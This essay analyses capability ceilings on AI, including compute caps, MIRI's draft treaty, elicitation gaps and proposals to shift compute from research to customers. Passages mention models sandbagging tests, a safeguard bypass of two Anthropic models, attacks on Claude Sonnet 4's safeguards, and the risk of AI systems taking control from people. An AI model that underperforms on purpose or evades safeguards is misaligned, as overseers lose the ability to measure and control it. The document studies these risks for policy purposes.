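# Can AI capability be held at a ceiling while deployment grows?

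## What a capability ceiling is and what it is meant to hold

A capability ceiling is a level of ability that someone intends an AI system not to exceed. A law, a treaty, a company's own policy or the technical design of a system can set one. People who want a ceiling usually also want the use of AI to keep growing. For example, a government might decide that today's AI models are capable enough for now, but want more hospitals, software firms and schools to rely on them. It would then want a rule that stops the models from getting stronger while more people use them, on more computers. A company can also choose to hold back its own models. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, while its existing models stayed on sale. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,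 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides an AI laboratory's computing power into three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. A government or company that wanted to cap capability while deployment grows would stop only the capability research. Capability could still rise, because computing power spent on serving customers can also make an existing model do things it could not do before, and some of those customers may be using it to do AI research.

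### How a model is trained and run

Current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, a developer passes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

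A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A single chip doing a million billion operations a second would need more than three hundred years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Under its rules, the European Union pays particular attention to models trained with more compute than that. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives the American threshold as 10^26 FLOP.

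Running the finished model is inference. When someone asks for help in planning a trip, the model computes an itinerary from weights that already encode something about geography, transport and food, and the weights are the same afterwards as they were before. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word is often one token, a rare one several. More tokens mean more computing, and they can buy a better answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that answered at once said "sugar cube". A system that first wrote out intermediate steps tried a pencil and a candle, dropped both, and got to the coffee bean. (Part of that gain comes from training, since developers also train such systems to produce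 useful steps.)

Most people use a model through a scaffold, software that developers build around it to give it tools, memory and a procedure for working in steps. A simple scaffold for programming lets the model run the code it has written, read the error message and try again. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which changes its weights a little after the main training. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand radiological images. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the hospital needs nobody's permission to do this, and the original developer cannot recall the weights.

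Any ceiling on ability also needs a unit of ability. The one that comes up most often is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in March 2025. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them, then runs an AI agent six times on each task. It fits a curve for the chance of success p against the human time t:

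p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The constants a and b come from the agent's results. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half, so log t = a/b. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The agent itself usually takes much less time.

The scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The best horizon has also grown quickly. It was about an hour in March 2025, and in November 2026 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*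 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks.

### Three things that "capability" can mean

A time horizon describes one agent in one set-up. People who talk about limiting capability may mean capability in this sense, or they may mean the best result anyone could get from the model's weights with the best prompts, tools and computing budget. They may also mean what all the running copies achieve together in a day or a year.

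A model's success rate and total output can both rise while its weights stay the same. In an invented example, a company finishes training Heron, a model that finds and repairs faults in payroll software, in January and never changes its weights again. At first Heron has no tools and may use 100,000 tokens per attempt, and it succeeds in 2 attempts out of 10. The company runs 1,000 copies, each making ten attempts a day, so Heron repairs 2,000 faults a day. By June the engineers have given it a way to run code, a file for notes and two million tokens per attempt, and it succeeds in 6 attempts out of 10. The attempts take longer, so each copy makes only four a day, but the company has bought more chips and runs 50,000 copies. Heron now repairs 120,000 faults a day, sixty times the January figure, yet an inspector who compared the January and June weights would find no difference.

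Freezing the weights does limit what Heron can do. Any fault too complex for it to repair with any prompt, tool or budget stays out of reach. But nobody can list those faults in January, because the list depends on tools that nobody has built yet.

A real experiment shows a larger jump than Heron's. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had a very small language model, with 1.2 billion weights, look for nine security flaws they had planted in a program. With a pipeline of pattern-matching rules, a hand-made collection of attacks and a tool that detects memory errors as the program runs, the model found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, it found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. This was one target with planted flaws, so the results are weak evidence about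 real software. A limit on the model would not have restricted the combination that found the flaws, even if, as a critic could argue, the rules and the attack collection found them and the model contributed little. Riegler and colleagues also cite a comparison in which a single model scored anywhere from about 20% to 80% on 89 command-line tasks, depending on the software around it.

Adding copies is a different kind of growth from adding tools. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. On this view, Heron's 50,000 copies raise its total output but do not change its time horizon.

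Problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check are an exception. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of success, 5,000 attempts would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.999^5000). How often attempts are independent has to be measured. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Copies of an agent share the same gaps in knowledge, so their attempts are not independent when a task requires knowledge the agent lacks.

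### Three places to set a ceiling

The oldest idea is to limit what goes into a model, above all training compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes a FLOP cap, which limits the operations an actor may use in a given period, from a hardware cap, which limits the chips an actor may own. For instance, a hardware cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) would allow five Nvidia H100 chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes another way to limit inputs, which is to use chips that can run models but cannot efficiently train them. A related proposal is to let data centers run only existing models.

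Inspectors can count inputs, but inputs are a good proxy for ability only under certain conditions. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two for a training threshold: advanced models must need large clusters of monitored chips, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold must be harmless. Both can fail over time. Developers find methods that reach the same ability with less compute. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a strong one (distillation), or use more compute at inference, which a training threshold does not register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats these as standing weaknesses of the approach. A cap would also do little to stop the search for better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined which known techniques researchers could still have discovered under various compute limits, and concluded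 that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A ceiling on measured abilities targets those abilities directly. The authorities or the company name an ability in advance, such as an AI system's copying itself to other computers without help, and commit to a response, such as halting development, if a test finds it. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that can substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks. Such a rule depends entirely on the test, regardless of how much compute the developer used or how clever the training method was.

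The third option leaves the model as it is and restricts who may use it and what it may connect to. In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for all customers. Riegler and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's account, the directive was prompted by a way to bypass the models' safeguards that amounted to asking them to read a codebase and fix its flaws.

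### Elicitation, and why absence is hard to show

Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into bringing out what a model can do, by way of prompts, scaffolds, larger budgets or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what the same model can do with better elicitation. If P(w, s) is the success rate of weights w in set-up s, and the evaluators used set-up s₀, then

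gap = max over s of P(w, s) − P(w, s₀)

The gap cannot be negative as long as s₀ is one of the available set-ups. Evaluators know only the last term, because the maximum is taken over every set-up that anyone might try, including those not yet invented. Fine-tuning changes w, so it widens the comparison further.

This is why a test can more easily show that an ability is present than that it is absent. One real success is enough to show that the ability is present, but a failure shows only that this set-up failed in this number of tries, which is often small. An agent with a true success rate of 39% would still fail six runs out of six about one time in twenty.

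Many failures are also shallow. METR (2024) published guidelines that sort failures by how easily more work would remove them. Some are spurious, as when a bug cuts off the end of the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its token budget unspent. Under the guidelines, evaluators should fix these or count the run as a success. Others are real, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should make an honest attempt to fix these and let the remaining failures stand. METR called the scheme informed guesswork because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. In companion experiments, METR (2024) measured how much later improvements added to the performance of agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, to estimate a safety margin on top of the measured score.

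How much elicitation is enough depends on whom the evaluators are standing in for. One company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, commits the company to using fine-tuning, teams of agents and whichever tools raise performance most, with resources to match those of the attackers it has in mind. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when this can work. A hundred full-time contractors may well outdo any lone terrorist, so their failure is some evidence that the terrorist would fail. But they cannot stand in for the entire machine-learning research community, which will have years to work on an open-weight model. While a model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can at least repeat the tests as scaffolds improve. A worse possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on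 a test.

Evidence that a model has a capability can also be wrong, but the errors are easier to find than errors in evidence that it lacks one, because someone can reread a supposed success but not an attempt that no one made. The model may have seen the answers during training, or the grader may be wrong. When Riegler and colleagues had an AI model grade attacks on the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the grader scored 40% of them as successful, but a person who read those responses found no usable harmful content in any of them.

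### Four questions for any ceiling

Ceilings as different as a treaty and a software setting become comparable when one puts the same questions to each:

1. What does the rule hold fixed?
2. Who can check that it is holding?
3. What raises performance without breaking the rule?
4. How long does the ceiling last?

The June 2026 suspension was a short trial of a capability ceiling. It cut off access to two named models but did not change their weights or limit anyone's ability to build scaffolds. Compliance was easy to check because any customer could see that the models were gone. Performance could still rise elsewhere, since Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards. The directive ended on 30 June, after about three weeks, when government researchers had tested the suspended models' safeguards and judged them very strong.

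## A treaty cap on training compute: the proposed limit of 10^24 operations

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of very capable AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of mental work, for decades if necessary. People could keep using the AI they already have. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already set out a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

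The MIRI draft contains numerical limits, definitions and inspection rights, so readers can work out where its ceiling would hold and where it would fail. MIRI writes that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

### What the draft allows and forbids

The draft treaty forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer who wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. US and Chinese inspectors at the data center must then each approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. An international technical body would run the system and could exempt projects such as self-driving cars or medical technology, even above the limit.

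Models that exist when the treaty takes effect stay legal whatever their size. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them open-weight, and saw no feasible way to stop people from using those. In the treaty's first years, the most capable AI that people could lawfully use would therefore be a model that predates it. The capability ceiling would depend mostly on when the treaty took effect.

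Enforcing the cap depends on finding chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors would check that the chips were not being used for forbidden training. The 16-chip threshold is based on the training limits. At 8-bit precision an H100 can do about 2×10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job uses about half of that. Sixteen chips therefore need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

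At the same efficiency, a larger hidden cluster of 100 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months, and one of 1,000 chips would take twelve days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The cap is therefore weakest against a government that hides a few hundred chips and is willing to wait.

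### Why 10^24

MIRI would rather limit abilities directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then a dangerous model would exist. Inspectors can, however, count compute before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the drafters set the limit low largely because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could take over AI research. Formulas called scaling laws predict from a model's training compute how well it will guess the next token, but they assume fixed algorithms and data, and nobody can reliably translate that accuracy into real-world abilities.

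DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24. MIRI considered both to be near the frontier of 2025, and did not think even the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. A new model under the treaty could use at most about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's training compute, or a fifth of gpt-oss-120B's, which would cost around a million dollars. MIRI intended part of this margin to allow for better methods, since it expected any such treaty to take one to two years to come into effect.

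A higher limit would be easier to police, because a training run on 100,000 chips is harder to hide than one on 1,000. MIRI considered the danger of setting the limit too high more important. It set the lower threshold at 10^22 operations so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and because models trained with that much compute had so far seemed harmless.

MIRI also distinguishes its aim from that of someone worried about job losses, who might want a limit so low that no new model ever surpasses the existing ones. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, and would keep new models below the present frontier only as a precaution. By that standard, the treaty could succeed even if abilities rose somewhat, although it would have failed as a capability ceiling.

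### How the draft counts fine-tuning

The draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights to improve it. This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for successful attempts, but not prompting. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which is any training after the first large stage, and to all further training of a pre-treaty model. Developers could not reduce the count by calculating with lower-precision numbers, because inspectors would use the raw total or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

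For a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, 10^23 FLOP is 2.5% of the original training compute. That is more than fine-tuning usually takes, so a hospital could still adapt such a model to its own scans. But a little post-training can have large effects. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists an estimate that single post-training techniques are usually worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. On science and mathematics tests, the first models trained to reason in steps improved as much as they would have with about ten times more compute. The limit would rule out the most compute-intensive post-training of old models but still allow post-training that uses less compute.

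The definitions also have gaps. As written, the 10^23 limit covers the post-training of new models too, although the drafters' notes say they meant it for old ones. Each limit applies to a single run, and there is no rule for adding up successive runs. A developer could therefore train an old model further in repeated runs of 9×10^21 FLOP, each below the level that needs approval. The inspectors would presumably call this evasion, but the draft gives them no clear basis for doing so.

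Distillation, in which an old model writes training material for a new one, is a harder problem. Generating the material changes no weights, so it is not a training run, yet it can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its larger teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Inspectors would see the training data of any run above 10^22 FLOP and could object. If they did not object, distillation would help new models catch up with the best pre-treaty models, but by itself it would not take them further, because the material comes from the old model.

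### Thresholds already in law

Existing laws also use compute thresholds, but only to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing one. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers for breaches begins in August 2026.

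California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers above it must report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Neither law limits how large a model a company may train.

The difference is just as large for modified models. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if it used more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, that threshold would be about 1.3×10^24 FLOP, thirteen times what the treaty would allow anyone to use to modify it.

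### Why a fixed cap does not fix ability

How much ability a given amount of compute buys depends on the training methods and the data. Researchers express this as effective compute:

E = g × C

Here C is the number of operations a developer spends, and g is how many times more compute the methods of a chosen starting year would have needed for the same result. Suppose that each year's methods need a third of the compute that the previous year's needed for the same result. Then g is 3^t after t years, or 27 after three years. A developer who then trains a model with 10^24 FLOP gets a result that would have taken 2.7×10^25 FLOP with the starting year's methods. That is over five times the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, but the inspectors would have recorded 10^24 FLOP every year.

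At this rate, the treaty's safety margin is small. The cap is a fourfold difference in training compute from DeepSeek-R1, which fifteen months of progress would make up, and a fivefold difference from gpt-oss-120B, which would take less than eighteen months. If the treaty took as long to come into force as MIRI expected, a permitted training run could match those models on the day it took effect.

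The technical body could respond by lowering the cap. The table shows how far the cap would have to fall in three years at several rates of improvement.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What a 10^24 FLOP run is worth after three years | Cap that keeps effective compute at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8×10^24 | 1.3×10^23 |
| 3-fold | 2.7×10^25 | 3.7×10^22 |
| 10-fold | 10^27 | 10^21 |
| 50-fold | 1.25×10^29 | 8×10^18 |

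In the 10-fold case, sixteen H100s could break the lowered cap in less than a day, so the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall along with the cap. Even if the limit fell only threefold a year, it would drop from sixteen H100s to about half of one chip after three years. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. They doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

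A cap on compute alone would still slow progress considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If better methods contribute another threefold gain each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a cap would cut that growth to threefold.

### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which covers only pre-training and uses language models from 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure the yearly fall in the least compute used to reach each level of ability. The median fall across levels was 16-fold, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement was about 60-fold. For the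 following year he expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a similar comparison, with a median of about tenfold and individual cases ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold. Epoch AI's newest estimate, from 2026, is also about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

These estimates rest on few data points, because companies seldom publish their training compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, scored about the same and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 5^12-fold improvement in compute efficiency, more than 200 million-fold. Companies also train models to do well on popular tests, which exaggerates progress. Still, several different methods all give more than twofold a year, and Epoch AI considers "several times per year" reasonably safe.

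Scher measured catch-up, the fall in the training compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. This is the right measure for judging how soon permitted models would match the old ones, but it is weaker evidence about how soon they would surpass them, because part of catch-up comes from distilling existing models.

There is also reason to think a cap would slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older one. The transformer's compute savings grew with scale, from a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP to a factor of 26 at 3×10^16. At 10^16 FLOP, all algorithmic progress over ten years may have amounted to only about 20-fold, against an estimated 3,360-fold at the largest scales. Some of what looks like new ideas may therefore be a few old ideas that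 save more compute as developers train larger models, and that source of progress would end if nobody could train above 10^24 FLOP.

It is uncertain how far this helps the treaty. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, but the conclusions extrapolate to 10^23. The experiments also did not test better data, to which Epoch AI attributes a large share of recent gains. Epoch AI observes that AI abilities rose over the year before its article with little growth in training compute. A cap would create roughly the same conditions, except that no one was restricting research at the time.

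Estimates of the price of AI often get mixed up with these, but they measure the price of running a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies cut their profit margins. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of graduate-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to under fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

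*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes by studying only open models, where competition leaves less room for high margins, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. This leaves a factor of about three a year. The 13-fold figure should therefore not go into the formula for effective compute, though it shows how quickly an ability becomes affordable once it exists.

### A filter or a ban

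The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data can make a small model stronger than a large one, and the count may miss gains from post-training and inference compute. There is also no agreed way to count operations.

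One of Hooker's examples is Falcon-180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outscored a year later. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per training token, training Falcon took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP and training the Llama model about 7×10^23. The treaty's limit would have banned Falcon but allowed the higher-scoring Llama model.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They accept that compute is a crude proxy and recommend it as a first filter. A regulator cannot examine every model, and compute is easy to measure, known before training starts and open to outside checks. Training that uses more compute also costs more, so small developers stay out of scope. Developers' obligations should then depend on closer tests of the models above the threshold.

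This defence works well for the European and Californian laws. If their thresholds cover a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork, and if they miss a dangerous one, a regulator can still act, at least in Europe. The defence is weak for the treaty, which uses compute to decide which models may exist at all. MIRI concedes most of Hooker's points but answers that compute would track ability much better if nobody were allowed to improve the methods. The technical body would also test models from the monitored range and adjust the thresholds if the models were stronger than expected. The case for banning models based on their training compute therefore depends on the treaty's research restrictions.

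### Restricting the research

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, the design of more efficient AI chips, and advances in making them. The technical body would classify this research as either controlled, which governments must monitor, or banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. The technical body could also extend the rules to approaches other than machine learning. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

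One of the two main ways the ban would affect researchers is through a list of approved techniques. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on that list, and inspectors would read the code to check. Someone who secretly found a better method could not use it in a monitored run without showing it to the inspectors.

The proposal also includes surveillance of people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and offers of asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences and that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

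Two large intelligence services could track 5,000 people, but whether that would be enough depends on how much work a useful discovery takes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used at most 10^18 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the level at which monitoring begins. A small group could run experiments of that size on a few legal chips without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

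If many discoveries help only at large scale, a secret method would be hard to test on a small cluster and risky to use on a large one. The list of approved techniques would then do more than the interviews to hold the ceiling. MIRI describes its position as a gamble that no illicit method would make 10^22 FLOP enough for a superintelligence.

The draft's restrictions are weakest on data. In principle they cover it, because the draft counts selecting and generating data among the methods for building frontier models, but much of this work is ordinary business. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in a year, according to Epoch AI. An inspector can check an algorithm against a list of approved ones, but would find it much harder to decide when a better collection of worked chemistry problems becomes forbidden research.

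The drafters acknowledge that the restrictions would also have serious drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Governments would gain powers that an authoritarian ruler could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people would be a far greater threat to freedom. This reply is convincing only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. A government that merely wanted to protect jobs or give its schools time to adapt would find it hard to justify banning publications.

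Such bans have precedents, though not all are settled law. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the doctrine was constitutional. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, found peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists, and Scher and colleagues suggest that something similar could help AI researchers whom the treaty put out of work.

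On paper, the ceiling would last indefinitely. The United States and China would both have to agree to raise the cap, while the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for thirty days if delay were dangerous. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters. The drafters point out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite sanctions, and they authorise military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

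How long the cap would last in practice depends on who does the research. The treaty's measures against secret research are all designed for human researchers. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves, and that if they could, governments would have to control what models do as well as how developers train them. Models released since then can complete much longer tasks. A treaty signed now would leave those models in lawful use, and some of them could work on the methods it forbids people to study.

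## Running existing models while forbidding new training

MIRI's draft treaty would still let developers train models with up to 10^24 FLOP. A simpler rule would ban the leading companies from any training but let them keep selling the models they have. In August 2026, a group of AI forecasters proposed such a rule for the United States in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to work out how to deliberately slow AI development.

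### All computing power to customers

In the strictest version, a company would have to use all its compute to run inference for outside customers. It could not train models, run experiments or use its own models for research, and any chips its customers didn't need would sit idle. The company would keep earning money from its existing products. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose this with little preparation, and intends it as a stopgap until new rules allow training to resume.

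Deployment could grow a great deal under such a rule, because the leading companies use much of their compute for research. Two of the forecasters, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an illustrative breakdown of one company's compute, before and after a milder limit on research:

| Use of compute | No limit | Milder limit |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 66% | 20% |
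| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking customers' requests for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If this company used all but the idle 7% of its compute to serve customers, it would have almost five times as much for them as before. It might struggle to sell that much more compute at current prices, but a chip shortage would not limit deployment.

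A ban on new training fixes a model's weights but not the results customers get from them, as in the invented example of Heron, the payroll model. The chips no longer used for training would make it cheaper to run extra copies and allow larger token budgets.

The AI Futures Project names two main weaknesses. First, companies might prepare training data in advance and use it when training resumes, which would add to the danger of a rapid catch-up. Second, human engineers would keep making inference more efficient. If they halved the computing needed for each token, a customer would get twice as many tokens for the same money.

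A 100% rule would also stop the large experiments that AI safety research often needs. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt these experiments. But much research advances both safety and capabilities, and the project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell the two apart.

A purely American pause would also be short. The forecasters put the US lead over China at four to eight months, but they estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies paused, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from new American models and methods. After that year, the most capable models would come from companies the pause didn't cover, and the United States would have to choose between ending the pause and falling behind.

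### A share for safety research

Under the milder version, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers. It must also either use at least 25% for safety research that it publishes or donate that share to non-profits working on AI safety. The remaining 5% can go to capabilities research, including training.

Requiring companies to publish their work is meant to spare the regulator from deciding what counts as safety research. A company that used the 25% to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor, so it would have little reason to try. But a company may also keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid publishing them, and the experiments would then reveal less about the models people use. The forecasters would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies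 used all of it for capabilities. They would let companies withhold some details, such as code that reveals a model's design, and raise the minimum to 25% once the arrangement worked.

The AI Futures Project modelled how much the 70/25/5 split would slow AI down, assuming the split begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. It also assumed that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly, which makes the effective capabilities share 10%. In the later proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. This is their term for the very fast progress they expect once AI systems do most AI research. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking control from people, and would use it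 to put a more durable agreement in place, such as MIRI's treaty.

A simple formula gives some idea of why even a severe cut in research compute does not stop progress. It comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to argue for limits on research compute:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labor, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. Software progress means better methods and excludes gains from larger training runs. If the company in the table cut C from 66% to 10% of its compute and L stayed the same, software progress would continue at (10/66)^0.45, or about 43%, of its former speed. If it cut C to 15%, progress would continue at about 51%. The true slowdown would probably be larger, because AI systems now do part of the research labor and run on the same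 restricted chips. At zero compute the formula gives zero progress, which is too low, since people can still think of better ways to run old models.

Another drawback of using percentages as a capability ceiling is that a 5% share represents more compute whenever the company buys more chips. If a company's total compute doubled every year, 5% of it would, within four years, exceed the 66% that the company in the example started with. A 100% inference rule does not have this problem. To account for growing compute, the AI Futures Project would measure the abilities of companies' internal models, for instance with an index that combines many benchmarks, and adjust the shares. It also points out that a constant share provides most of the extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak, although time would be more valuable later, when the dangers are greater and AI systems could do more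 of the safety work.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) questions whether compute for safety research has to come from capabilities research. Gan models a company that divides its chips among customers, safety research and capabilities research, under a regulator who limits how much service customers may lose. In a scenario where development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. These numbers depend on an assumed relationship between safety research and risk, which nobody has measured. On Gan's figures, someone concerned only with catastrophe could get most of the benefit without a ceiling.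 But the policy doesn't change when new abilities arrive, so it wouldn't help someone who wants abilities to stay where they are.

Supporters of moving compute from research to customers disagree about when to start. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits would be good by the time companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and only some of them think strict limits today would clearly be good. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes that if automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk, the government should give companies incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to other work, including inference and new applications.

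### Supporting rules and auditors

Serving customers produces material a company could use to train its next model, such as conversations and worked solutions to hard problems. The AI Futures Project therefore adds two rules. Companies must agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customers' data or on anything else they keep from serving customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, 2% of the company's compute serves customers whose conversations are then used for training, and they count that 2% as capabilities research.

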